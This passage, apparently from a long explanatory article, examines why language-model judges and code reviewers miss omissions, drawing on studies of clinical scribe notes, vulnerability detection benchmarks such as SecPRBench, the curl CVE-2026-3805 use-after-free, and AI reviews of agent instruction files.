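Other researchers have mostly found a difference in the same direction. Fox and colleagues cite *Judging is not enumerating* (2026), in which models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. They also cite a study of mental-health chatbots that found the opposite, though it used a different task and measure.

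### Why rewording and voting did not help

Paired discrimination is a generous measure because, in practice, a judge sees a single note with no clean version to compare it with. Its performance then depends on how often it flags notes with an omission (its detection rate) compared with how often it flags clean ones (its false-alarm rate). The table shows four of the eight designs.

| What the judge checks and how it answers | Detection | False alarms |
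|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Telling the judge to look for omissions quadrupled its detection rate, but its false-alarm rate rose almost as much. Anyone who tested it only on flawed notes would miss the rise in false alarms and think the instruction had worked.

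Suppose the judge assigns each note a level of suspicion and flags the note if that level passes a threshold. If notes with and without omissions arouse nearly the same suspicion, lowering the threshold flags more of both. An instruction to look for omissions lowers the threshold, and asking for a score happened to raise it, but neither does much to separate the two groups. Voting averages out random variation between runs, so if the judge's typical suspicion is nearly the same for both groups, eight votes mostly make its verdicts more consistent.

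A judge that Fox and colleagues use commercially was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, but adding one to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Even then, the judge's paired discrimination was only 0.56.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model rewrite it based on its mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One search produced a prompt that did better on the 20 consultations used to choose which rewrites to keep. But on 47 other consultations, it raised the best ordinary judge's paired discrimination by 0.004, far less than the variation between runs.

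An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check them one by one. That prompt also did poorly, probably because the judge had no reasoning budget and could write at most 1,024 tokens, which left little room to follow the instruction. When Fox and colleagues gave the judge more room, the prompt became one of the two methods that worked.

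### Listing what should be there

The question "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell the judge what to look for. "Does the note record the patient's clindamycin allergy?" does, and the judge can answer it by searching the note. Both successful methods replace the general question with many specific ones. Fox and colleagues designed the other method as a sequence of steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
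2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. The GEPA prompt, which does the listing and checking in one response, flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones, at about a tenth of the cost per note. But it returns only a score, so a doctor still has to find what is missing, whereas the step-by-step method identifies the missing fact.

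Fox and colleagues tested how much the list helps on its own by giving it to an ordinary judge and still asking for a single score. On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, the judge's paired discrimination for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the step-by-step method, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

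How those verdicts are combined also matters. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact barely changes the average. The clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and the notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cutoff based on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods did especially badly when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but restated elsewhere. The step-by-step method flagged none of these 57 notes, and the GEPA prompt flagged four. A list of expected facts is also a poor way to find invented ones, so a separate check for false claims is still needed.

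The size of the gain may be overstated. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software, designed the step-by-step method, and chose the final rules for both methods after seeing some results. They also built the test by listing facts from transcripts, which may favour judges that do the same. However, a cruder listing method with different prompts did about as well on paired discrimination. The benefit may also be smaller for better models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the facts, the step-by-step method detected 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% when Gemini scored the whole note, both at a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

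The rates also changed on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found nothing. The GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the GEPA prompt's cutoff for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

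### Applying the method to code

The same approach can turn "Are any permission checks missing?" into questions about particular places in the code. Suppose `get_invoice` is one of four endpoints in a small application. The reviewer first lists the endpoints. Many web frameworks can print this list, so it needn't depend on what a model notices. For each endpoint, the reviewer then writes down who should be able to use it, and either identifies the line of code that enforces that rule or records that there isn't one.

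| Endpoint | Who may use it | Where the code enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| View an invoice | Its owner | Nowhere |
| Pay an invoice | Its owner | `pay_invoice`, line 14 |
| Download an invoice as a PDF | Its owner | `require_login`, but this only checks that the user has logged in |
| Delete an invoice | Staff | `delete_invoice`, line 31 |

The first row exposes the missing check in `get_invoice`. The PDF row shows why the question has to be precise. The answer to "Is there a permission check?" would be yes, even though any logged-in customer can download any invoice. Asking which line compares the invoice's owner with the user would reveal that no line does.

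That answer can still be wrong, because the check may be in code that runs before the function. A tester can find out by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's invoice.

This example only illustrates the method, and we can't infer from the results on clinical notes how much it would raise recall on code. A judge of clinical notes has a transcript that shows what the note should contain. Code shows which endpoints exist, but it may not show who should be allowed to use them. If the programmer hasn't written that down, the reviewer has to guess, and a wrong guess can lead the reviewer to miss a flaw or report one that doesn't exist.

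The list can also be incomplete. A printout of web addresses may leave out scheduled jobs and WebSocket connections, and the agents in DryRun's test omitted the login check on WebSocket connections. A model writing the list from memory may stop too early.

A complete list of endpoints helps only with the properties the reviewer checks. The login page at the start of this section would pass a review of permissions, because anyone may try to log in. Finding its flaw requires another column for rate limits. If the question in that column is "Does the code have a rate limiter?", the reviewer will find `limit_logins` and answer yes. As with the restated facts in the clinical notes, the limiter exists but is in the wrong place. A better question is "What limits the number of requests to this endpoint?" But Help Net Security points out that the number of requests a service should accept often isn't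 written in the code, so the reviewer may not know whether a limit is low enough.

### Reviewing unfinished patches

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 154 attempts by a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 to fix reported issues in Python software. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests, which the agent couldn't see. In 76 of the failures, the *patch* (the agent's proposed change) was missing something necessary, such as a branch, an implementation or a check. Only nine broke something that had worked before, and in the other 16 the agent changed no code.

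One of the 76 was a change to the web framework Django. The issue required a setting to reject anything other than `True` or `False`. The agent added a test and a check that the value was in the pair `(True, False)`. The patch looks finished, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check lets 1 through. A reviewer with a list of required checks could easily mark this one as done.

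Guo and colleagues gave the attempts to six other models, which had to accept each patch, reject it or mark it as uncertain. Given only the issue and the patch, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted all nine unfinished patches in a set of 32 attempts. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects.

The AI reviewers caught far more omissions when they were told what was missing. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and removed one piece of logic from each, leaving code that still ran. When the review material named the missing piece, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53% to 100%, and Llama's rose from 7% to 100%. An otherwise identical but empty section did not produce this gain. However, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it, and a real reviewer would have to work that out.

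On the real attempts, an automatic system organized the evidence and suggested what might be missing, without checking whether its suggestions were right. In the set of 32, GPT-4.1 now rejected 91% of the defective patches, but also 86% of the acceptable ones. Fox and colleagues found a similar problem with the cruder listing method. It listed about 62 unchecked facts per consultation, including many that a good note would leave out, and as a result it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

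The reviewers did far better with reliable test results. On the remaining 122 attempts, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of defective patches and 62% of acceptable ones with the unchecked evidence. With the official test results, it judged all 122 correctly. Those tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so this mainly shows that the model could use a decisive answer when it had one.

Guo and colleagues then tried to judge patches without the official tests. Their system looked for errors that each patch introduced, and it had a model write new tests, keeping only those that failed on the original code. It sent unresolved cases to Llama. The system caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Only 30% of the patches that passed one of the new tests were correct, barely more than the 26% of all patches in the set. The new tests often did not check the missing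 behaviour.

The study had only nine patches that broke something, too few to show that unfinished work is harder to spot than other mistakes. But it suggests that reviewers using a list of possible omissions need a reliable way to check each item, or they may reject nearly everything.

### Do people have the same difficulty?

In one experiment, people did about as well with omissions as with factual errors, although they should do worse with omissions if these are hard to notice simply because there is nothing to see. Biro and colleagues, who also studied scribes, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.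 Fox and colleagues describe the rate as roughly the same for omissions and factual errors.

This makes it more plausible that something about language models, such as attention, causes the gap. But four flawed drafts are too few to show that people have no such gap, and editing replies to patients is a different task from checking notes against a transcript. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, concludes instead that omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians to identify. Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite found that clinicians with the source document caught 50.4% of omissions and that radiologists caught 61.8% of missing words in reports. Neither figure comes with a comparable one for false statements.

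Attention alone also doesn't easily explain the experiment in which Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of facts. The list gave the judge text to attend to, but most of the gain came from the separate verdicts. So part of the problem may be that a model asked one broad question doesn't work through all the specific checks needed to answer it. An experienced doctor may make some of these checks from habit, such as looking for allergies in every note. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have people and models review the same notes, with omissions and false statements planted in them. Fox and colleagues did not test people on their notes.

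## Why a list of flaws ends too soon

A model may answer correctly when a programmer asks whether `get_invoice` lets customers read each other's invoices, yet leave that flaw out when the programmer asks for every vulnerability in the function. In the first case, the model only has to answer yes or no about a possible flaw the programmer has named. To list every vulnerability, it has to come up with each candidate itself and decide after each finding whether to add another or end the list.

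Some prompts don't allow a complete list. The prompt for *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a model built to detect vulnerabilities, requires a verdict on whether a function is vulnerable and allows exactly one type of weakness in the answer, so even a perfect answer for `get_invoice` would omit one of its two flaws.

### More flaws, lower recall

*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of flaws in a file to test whether models list them all when the request allows it. The model Qwen2.5-32B rewrote GitHub source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens to include one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities, with about 1,000 files for each combination of flaw count and programming language. Five models then received the files, definitions of 25 common types of weakness, and instructions to identify all the vulnerabilities and return only their types.

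The table shows the recall of each model on the files written in C.

| Model | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91% | 55% | 44% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 24% | 21% | 15% |

The models' lists were accurate but short. Precision stayed above 99% throughout, and if the extra flaws had led the models to guess, wrong types would have lowered it. Qwen2.5-72B named about 1.6 of three flaws, 2.2 of five and 3.5 of nine, so its lists grew much more slowly than the number of flaws. Pushkar and colleagues call this *count bias*, an idea they take from *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test of multiple-choice questions that each have at least two right answers.

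Early stopping alone could produce a pattern like this, but a constant chance of stopping doesn't fit the results. Suppose a model recognizes every flaw in a file, never reports a false one, and has a 25% chance of ending the list after each finding. With nine flaws, it would report 3.7 on average, for a recall of 41% and a precision of 100%. With three flaws, its recall would be 77%, whereas Qwen2.5-72B's was only 55%.

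The models may also have failed to detect some of the flaws. Pushkar and colleagues never asked about the flaws one at a time, so their test can't distinguish flaws a model didn't detect from flaws it detected but left out.

A third possibility is that some of the flaws were never inserted. Pushkar and colleagues do not report checking that Qwen2.5-32B planted every flaw they asked for, and Fox and colleagues often failed when they tried to plant omissions in clinical notes. If Qwen inserted only four of nine flaws, a perfect reviewer would have a measured recall of 44% and a precision of 100%, close to the better models' scores.

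Precision was also surprisingly high. Code from GitHub has flaws of its own, and Pushkar and colleagues warn that reporting one would lower a model's precision. Yet precision was 100% to two decimal places in 14 of the 20 tests on C files.

The results for C++ and JavaScript were broadly similar to those for C, but the Python results were different. Qwen2.5-72B's recall on Python was 49% with one flaw, 36% with three, 42% with five and 49% with nine. (The published Python figures for Mistral are identical to its C figures, presumably because of a copying error.) The scoring is also loose, because a model gets credit for identifying the right type of weakness without locating it.

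All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The four with published sizes have 24 to 72 billion parameters. None reasons at length before answering, and the instruction to return only the types kept them from writing out any reasoning. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

SecPRBench tests current models, but it scores each change against a single known flaw, so it can't show what happens as flaws accumulate. Yang and colleagues found that every reviewer had lower recall on changes that touched more than five files, although the difference was not statistically clear for two of them. Recall may have dropped because there was more code to search, whereas Pushkar and colleagues kept the amount of code roughly constant. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a test built from 2,269 real review tasks and found that models were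 more likely to miss complex or inconspicuous flaws.

### Judging one candidate and listing them all

To separate recognizing from listing, researchers have to ask the same model for both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, did this with simple puzzles. (They are not the group that built PRGuard.)

In their formal setup, V is the set of all candidates and S\* is the set of correct ones. *Judging* takes one candidate from V and answers whether it belongs to S\*. *Listing* produces a set Ŝ that should equal S\*. An omission is a member of S\* that is not in Ŝ, and a false entry is a member of Ŝ that is not in S\*.A language model writes its list from left to right, so the probability that it produces a particular list of k entries is

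P(list) = P(entry 1) × P(entry 2 | entry 1) × … × P(entry k | entries 1 to k−1) × P(stop | entries 1 to k)

Each factor depends on what the model has already written. The last one is the decision to stop, which has no counterpart in judging.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues made 240 lists of 15 English words and paired each with a rule, such as "has 8 or more letters" or "contains a double letter". A program can apply these rules, so the answer key is complete and indisputable. In the listing task, the model was given all 15 words and wrote down the ones that fit. In the judging task, it answered yes or no about each word in a separate call. Both tasks supplied the candidate words, so the model didn't have to generate any.

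Chen and colleagues also asked three of the models to write the rule as a short Python function, then ran the function on the words. For the first rule, the function could be as simple as `return len(w) >= 8`. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Listing | Judging | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
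| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | not tested |

Larger models were better at both listing and judging, but the gap between the two stayed at 0.25 or more, except in two Llama models, where it was 0.13 and 0.19. For rules about numbers, such as "is prime", Qwen2.5-72B judged essentially every number correctly, but its lists scored only 0.787.

The near-perfect functions show that the models understood the rules but had trouble applying them to a whole list. Writing these functions was relatively easy, however, because the prompt stated the rule and the model only had to translate it. A programmer who asks for all the flaws in some code rarely has such an exact definition.

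### How much of the gap comes from stopping

Chen and colleagues also tested a format in which the model had to mark each of the 15 words true or false, so it no longer had to decide when to stop. Scores rose by 0.09 for the 3B model, 0.02 for the 7B and 0.13 for the 14B, but remained 0.23 to 0.30 below the scores for judging. For these models, most of the gap therefore has a cause other than deciding when to stop. The 3B model often wrote words that weren't on the list.

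The result was different for the 72B model. In a similar test, it scored 0.483 with an ordinary list, 0.714 when it gave a yes or no for every word in a single answer, and 0.718 with separate calls. Making the model go through all the words removed nearly the whole gap between the list and separate calls, without extra calls.

A poor list can also be too long. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, wrote 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 fit the rule. Both false entries and omissions therefore contribute to the gap in F1. The vulnerability lists in Pushkar and colleagues' test, by contrast, contained almost no false entries.

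### Where reasoning helps

The models in these experiments answered immediately. Chen and colleagues also tested two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without a small amount of reasoning before the answer. They gave these models the word lists and a second task, which was to read a description of a function and write a *test suite* for it. A test suite is a set of tests that should accept every correct version of the function and reject all others. A correct program that the suite rejects counts as an omission, because the suite has left it out of the programs it accepts.

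| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Word lists | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Test suites | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Test suites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

On the word lists, reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Opus. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a model with room to reason can apply the rule to one word after another before it answers. A test suite has no such rule to apply, since the model has to work out from a description what every correct program would do. Reasoning helped Opus there without closing the gap, and it didn't help GPT-5.1. (The apparent increase for GPT-5.1 could be chance.)

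Test suites are only a loose parallel to lists of flaws. An unfinished list leaves flaws out, but the most common fault in the Qwen2.5-14B test suites that Chen and colleagues examined was a wrong expectation. One suite rejected a correct program because it required an error message for malformed input that the description never mentioned.

Code review requests range between the two tasks. "Find every query that joins text from a request to database code" is close to a rule, and a model could write a search program for it instead of listing the places from memory. "Find everything an attacker could misuse" can't be reduced to a short rule. Chen and colleagues tested neither request, so it is still unknown how much reasoning helps a model list vulnerabilities.

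### Having a second reviewer check the list

If the first list of flaws is incomplete, a second reviewer might add the missing ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Some lists were intact, some had two wrong words added, and others had two correct words removed. The reviewer had to say which words to remove and which to add.

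Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the planted extra words but only 10% of the planted omissions, and Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% and 15%. This is the six- to sevenfold difference that Fox and colleagues cite. The 72B model caught 38% of the omissions, which reduced the difference to a factor of 2.3. But it added an average of 5.5 unsupported words to lists that needed none, compared with about one for the smaller models. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of those additions may have been right.

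False alarms partly explain why GPT-5.1 seemed far more balanced when it reviewed word lists with mechanical rules. It caught 94% of the extra words and 64% of the omissions, a ratio of only 1.5, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the intact lists and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for omissions, a ratio of about 3, and the margin of error for omissions includes zero. An earlier run of the same test gave a ratio of about 7. A ratio is unstable when its denominator may be zero, and Chen and colleagues advise against relying on it.

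On the synonym lists, the corrected figure for omissions was −27 points, so GPT-5.1 added words to intact lists more often than it recovered missing ones. Subtracting false alarms from hits may be too harsh, because a hit requires the reviewer to name a word that the researchers removed, while any addition seems to count as a false alarm.

Some practical evidence also comes from a system that Chen and colleagues ran to generate school exercises. Models wrote the answer keys, and another step challenged them. Among the faulty keys, 316 left out a correct answer and 33 included a wrong one. From one round of challenges to the next, wrong inclusions fell and omissions rose. But the automatic grader that sorted these errors repeated a "fail" verdict only 25% of the time on questions of this kind, so the direction of these results is more credible than the exact numbers.

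### Why a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing

Chen and colleagues also argue that the problem would remain even if a reviewer could ask an infallible expert whether something is a flaw. The reviewer would still have to name each candidate, wouldn't know how many flaws there are, and couldn't ask about every candidate that isn't in the report.

For example, a report on `get_invoice` might contain only the injection on line 3. The reviewer asks the expert about the injection and about line 2, and the expert confirms the injection and says line 2 is safe. The report is complete if other code checks who owns the invoice before calling `get_invoice`, and otherwise it misses a flaw. The expert's two answers would be the same in either case. Only a question about ownership would tell the cases apart, and the reviewer can't ask it without having already thought of the missing flaw.

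More questions don't solve this as long as at least one candidate remains unnamed, because the two versions could differ in that candidate.

The argument applies to people as much as to models, but it has limits. A reviewer can still notice an omission by thinking of the right question. Someone who knew that the function had two flaws could tell that a report listing one was incomplete, though not which flaw was missing. And if the candidates form a short, known list, such as the 15 words in the experiment, a reviewer can ask about all of them and certify the result. A code review could be organized around such a list.

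### Turning one request into twenty questions

The small invoice application from the previous section has four endpoints, for viewing, paying, downloading and deleting an invoice. Suppose it has three flaws: the two in `get_invoice` and the missing ownership check on the PDF download. An open request to list all vulnerabilities takes one call to the model. If the model reports the injection and stops, recall is 33% and precision is 100%.

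The programmer could instead ask five questions about each endpoint:

1. Which line checks that this user may do this to this invoice?
2. Does text from the request enter a database query without a placeholder?
3. What limits how often one user can call this endpoint?
4. Does the response contain data that this user should not see?
5. What happens if the same request arrives twice?

That makes 20 questions. Asking each one separately takes 20 calls instead of one, and the model has to read the code each time. Three of the questions concern a real flaw, and the model could make a false claim on any of the other 17.

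If the model recognizes a real flaw 80% of the time when asked about it directly, it would find 2.4 of the three flaws on average. The number of false claims depends on how often it reports a flaw where there is none. The last column assumes that its mistakes are independent.

| False-alarm rate per question | Expected false claims | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 16% |
| 5% | 0.85 | 58% |
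| 20% | 3.4 | 98% |

At a false-claim rate of 5%, the programmer gets a report with about 2.4 true findings and 0.85 false ones instead of a report with one true finding, which is usually an improvement. But for a larger application with 300 endpoints, the same five questions take 1,500 calls and would produce about 75 false claims if nearly all the code is sound.

A single false-alarm rate is also a simplification, because the rate can vary by type of vulnerability. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports results by type for Qwen3-8B, a small model. Among the SQL injection samples, it flagged 99.1% of the safe ones. Among the insecure-cookie samples, it flagged none of the safe ones but caught only 8.3% of the flawed ones. Such a model would probably answer yes to the second question for all four endpoints, and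 three of those answers would be false. Testing each question on code with known answers would reveal this before anyone relied on the model.

Narrowing a request can also reduce false claims, but the model may then miss more real flaws. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model reviewing scientific code sometimes objected to correct programs because one step didn't solve the whole research problem. Reframing the task around that step cut the share of correct programs it flagged over eight readings from 68.7% to 36.0%. The share of defective programs it flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%, though that drop is less certain.

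The programmer could put all 20 questions in one form instead of making 20 calls, and require an answer in every row, much like the test in which Qwen2.5-72B went through every word. That model scored almost as well answering everything at once as it did with separate calls, but the 7B model fell from 0.646 to 0.471 and the 14B model from 0.734 to 0.590. With either method, a simple program can check for blank rows, so the model can't skip a question unnoticed, though it can still answer wrongly.

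None of the five questions would reveal that a payment endpoint lets the customer's browser set the price, which allows a customer to pay one cent for any invoice. The programmer can keep the original open request as a twenty-first call, or have a model derive more questions from the code. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) takes the second approach with a system called Creed, which infers what the developer believed about the code and treats any unreasonable or breakable belief as a vulnerability. For the payment endpoint, one such belief would be that the price in the request matches the price on the invoice.

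## Right place, wrong flaw

A review can also point to the right line and still miss the flaw there. Suppose a reviewer of `get_invoice` reports only this:

> Line 4 can show a customer someone else's invoice. Two invoices may have the same number, and `fetchone()` returns whichever comes first.

The first sentence is true, but the explanation is false if the database already rejects duplicate invoice numbers. In that case, the finding contains a false claim and still omits the real cause, which is the missing ownership check. A programmer who confirms that the numbers are unique has a reason to dismiss the warning, and a checker who discards the finding also discards the only sentence that mentions the real danger.

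### Where SecPRBench's reviewers went wrong

Yang and colleagues, who built SecPRBench, sorted all 779 of their eight models' misses by what the model had done, as the table shows. A "relevant file" is one a reader needs to understand the flaw.

| What the model did | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a different problem in a relevant file | 526 | 67.5% |
| Opened a relevant file but reported nothing | 168 | 21.6% |
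| Reported problems only in other files | 73 | 9.4% |
| Never opened a relevant file | 12 | 1.5% |

The last row is small largely because the diff nearly always includes a relevant file, so it is weak evidence of how well the models search. The first row accounts for 92.5% of GLM 5.3's misses and 84.1% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but only 54% to 62% for the three GPT models, which more often reported nothing.

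Yang and colleagues conclude that most misses are misdiagnoses rather than oversights, but their data support a weaker claim. A finding in the right file could be a failed attempt to explain the flaw, or the model could have never noticed the flaw and reported something else. Only about half of the reports in the first row name a function involved in the flaw.

The reviews of repaired code also suggest that many of these findings had little to do with the flaw. After a miss of the first kind, the same model's review of the repaired version still had a finding in a relevant file 88.6% of the time. Among reports with a single finding, the model reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time if that finding had correctly explained the flaw, but only 16% of the time if the judge had rejected it. This isn't proof, because a model that misreads a line may misread it again after the repair,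 but the 526 misses probably include many plain oversights.

A rejected finding can also be true. One flaw in OpenSSL let an overlong value overflow the memory set aside for it. When GLM reviewed the repaired version, it warned instead that too short a value would leave some of the memory uninitialized. This earned no credit because it was a different claim, but Yang and colleagues did not establish whether it was right. They also did not re-judge the 526 reports by hand, so nobody knows how many describe a second real bug or how many the judge should have accepted.

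### A leak, a logic bug or memory freed too soon?

CVE-2026-3805, a flaw in curl that is one of SecPRBench's cases, shows how close a wrong diagnosis can come to the right one. The flaw involves memory management in C, where a program requests a block of memory and must *free* it after use. If the program never frees the block, it has a *memory leak*, which wastes memory. If it frees the block and then reads it, it has a *use after free*, and may read whatever it has since stored there.

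The flaw affects downloads over SMB, a protocol for shared network drives. The original bug report, by rat5ak (2026), in *CVE-2026-3805*, triggers it by downloading `share1/file1` and then `share2/file2` from the same server. On the second download, curl does the following:

1. It creates a record for a new connection and stores the text `share2/file2` in a block of memory that belongs to this record.
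2. It replaces the slash with a marker that ends a piece of text, so the block now holds `share2` and `file2` separately.
3. It gives the download request a *pointer* to `file2`, meaning its address in memory, instead of a copy.
4. It finds that the connection from the first download is still available, so it discards the new record and frees the block.
5. It follows the pointer to measure the length of `file2`, and reads memory that it has already freed.

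curl's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026), the project's security advisory, rates the flaw as medium severity. In principle, curl could copy sensitive data from the freed memory into the message it sends, but the advisory says that an attacker would find this extremely hard to arrange and calls the risk minimal.

A nine-line change to one file introduced the flaw, and all eight models reported something in that file. Four said that curl leaked the block, and the three GPT models described a logic bug. GLM noted the central fact, that the pointer led into memory owned by the connection, but concluded that this was a leak and a future hazard rather than a use-after-free that could already happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, gave this report credit. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected it, and Yang and colleagues agreed with Opus.

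GLM was missing step 4. To see that curl can discard the connection record while the request still needs it, a reviewer has to know how curl reuses connections, which the nine changed lines don't show. Even the developers seem to have recognized the danger without removing it. The repair, in openSUSE's *File curl-CVE-2026-3805.patch of Package curl.43132*, deletes a comment warning that the pointer would lead to freed memory if the connection went first. (They may have written that comment after the change that the models reviewed.)

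The leak reports may also have been partly right. The repair makes the request responsible for its own path, but it also frees any old text in the connection record before storing new text there. This suggests that curl could leak memory as well.

### Which flaws are harder to diagnose

The curl flaw is hard to explain from one place in the code, and SecPRBench's results suggest this difficulty is common. Across the eight models, recall was 69.6% for flaws with one relevant file and 38.5% for flaws with five or more.

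Some of that drop could come from the size of the change, since flaws that span many files are more likely to be in large changes. But recall also fell among changes of similar size. In changes to two to five files, recall was 76.5% for flaws with one relevant file and 55.1% for flaws with more. In larger changes, it was 59.0% for flaws with one relevant file and 38.6% for flaws with five or more. Another part of the drop seems to come from V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Without V8, recall fell only from 70.3% to 51.6%, and eight of the remaining flaws had five or more relevant files.

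Recall also varied by type of flaw, averaging 73.1% for memory errors, such as a use after free, and 51.5% for logic errors. Logic errors made up 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found. This is probably because memory errors break rules that apply to every C program, so a reviewer can know in advance what to look for, while a logic error breaks a rule specific to the program, which means the reviewer first has to work out that rule.

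V8 also complicates this comparison, because it accounts for about a third of the logic errors and had the lowest recall of any project. With V8 excluded, every model still did worse on logic errors than on memory errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points, although several of those differences could be due to chance.

All these splits are observational. Yang and colleagues compared different flaws as they occurred in real projects and did not spread the same flaw over more files, so something else about the widely spread flaws could explain the lower recall. The splits also cover every kind of miss, so they don't show whether misdiagnoses in particular become more common.

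Chen and colleagues, who built the reviewer PRGuard, found a similar pattern with CodeRabbit. It identified 16 of 24 flaws when the evidence was in the files the change touched, but none of the seven that required evidence from other files. In one of their production cases, several parts of a program call the same payment operation, and a reviewer has to find the third caller, which skips verification.

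Giving the reviewer access to all the code may not be enough. Chen and colleagues let an agent built on OpenAI's Codex search entire projects for three flaws that a reviewer could confirm only by comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. No function call or import connected the two pieces of code, so the agent had to work out that they were comparable. In six runs, two for each flaw, it blocked the change four times but never identified the flaw. The sample is very small, but since the agent could open any file, its problem was apparently that it didn't know what to look for.

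### Whole files and single functions

Extra code can also distract a reviewer. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), a small test by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, used two real vulnerabilities in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. For each vulnerability, five models reviewed the whole file eight times and the vulnerable function alone eight times.

In 71 of the 80 whole-file runs, the main finding was about a different function or bug, although 18 of those responses also mentioned the right function. Only six runs produced an empty or refused response. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4's main finding correctly explained part of the mechanism in two of eight whole-file runs, and Claude Opus 4.6's never did. Opus reached the right function in seven runs, but only after starting with a wrong finding. When given only the function, both models explained part of the mechanism in all eight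 runs.

Having less code to review may have helped the models, but being given only the flawed function also showed them where the flaw was. A programmer who doesn't know its location would have to submit every function separately and deal with the false claims about the sound ones. For a flaw like curl's, isolating the function could also remove the code needed to explain it.

One of Semgrep's runs failed differently. DeepSeek R1's response mentioned all three components of the OpenBSD flaw, then concluded that "The code is safe".

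### When a reviewer praises the flaw

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), by a different group from the one that built SecPRBench, reports a similar reversal in reviews of *agent instruction files*. These text files, with names such as AGENTS.md, tell coding agents how to work on a project. A wrong instruction can affect everything an agent does there, and a compiler won't reject it.

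The study began with 2,870 pull requests that changed such files, from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The researchers collected the objections that human reviewers raised about the instructions in these pull requests. Two people checked each objection by looking at whether the author later changed the text, how the author replied, and whether the objection was correct. This left 1,962 objections as the answer key.

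Three AI products then reviewed the pull requests that the researchers could reconstruct, which contained 1,912 of the objections. The products had the full code but no web access. Two human judges gave credit only if they could quote a passage from the review that raised the same objection.

| Product and model | Objections recovered | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek v4-pro | 75 | 3.9% |
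| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |

Together, the products recovered 6.9%. Codex came last partly because about a third of its reviews were very short and did not engage with the instructions.

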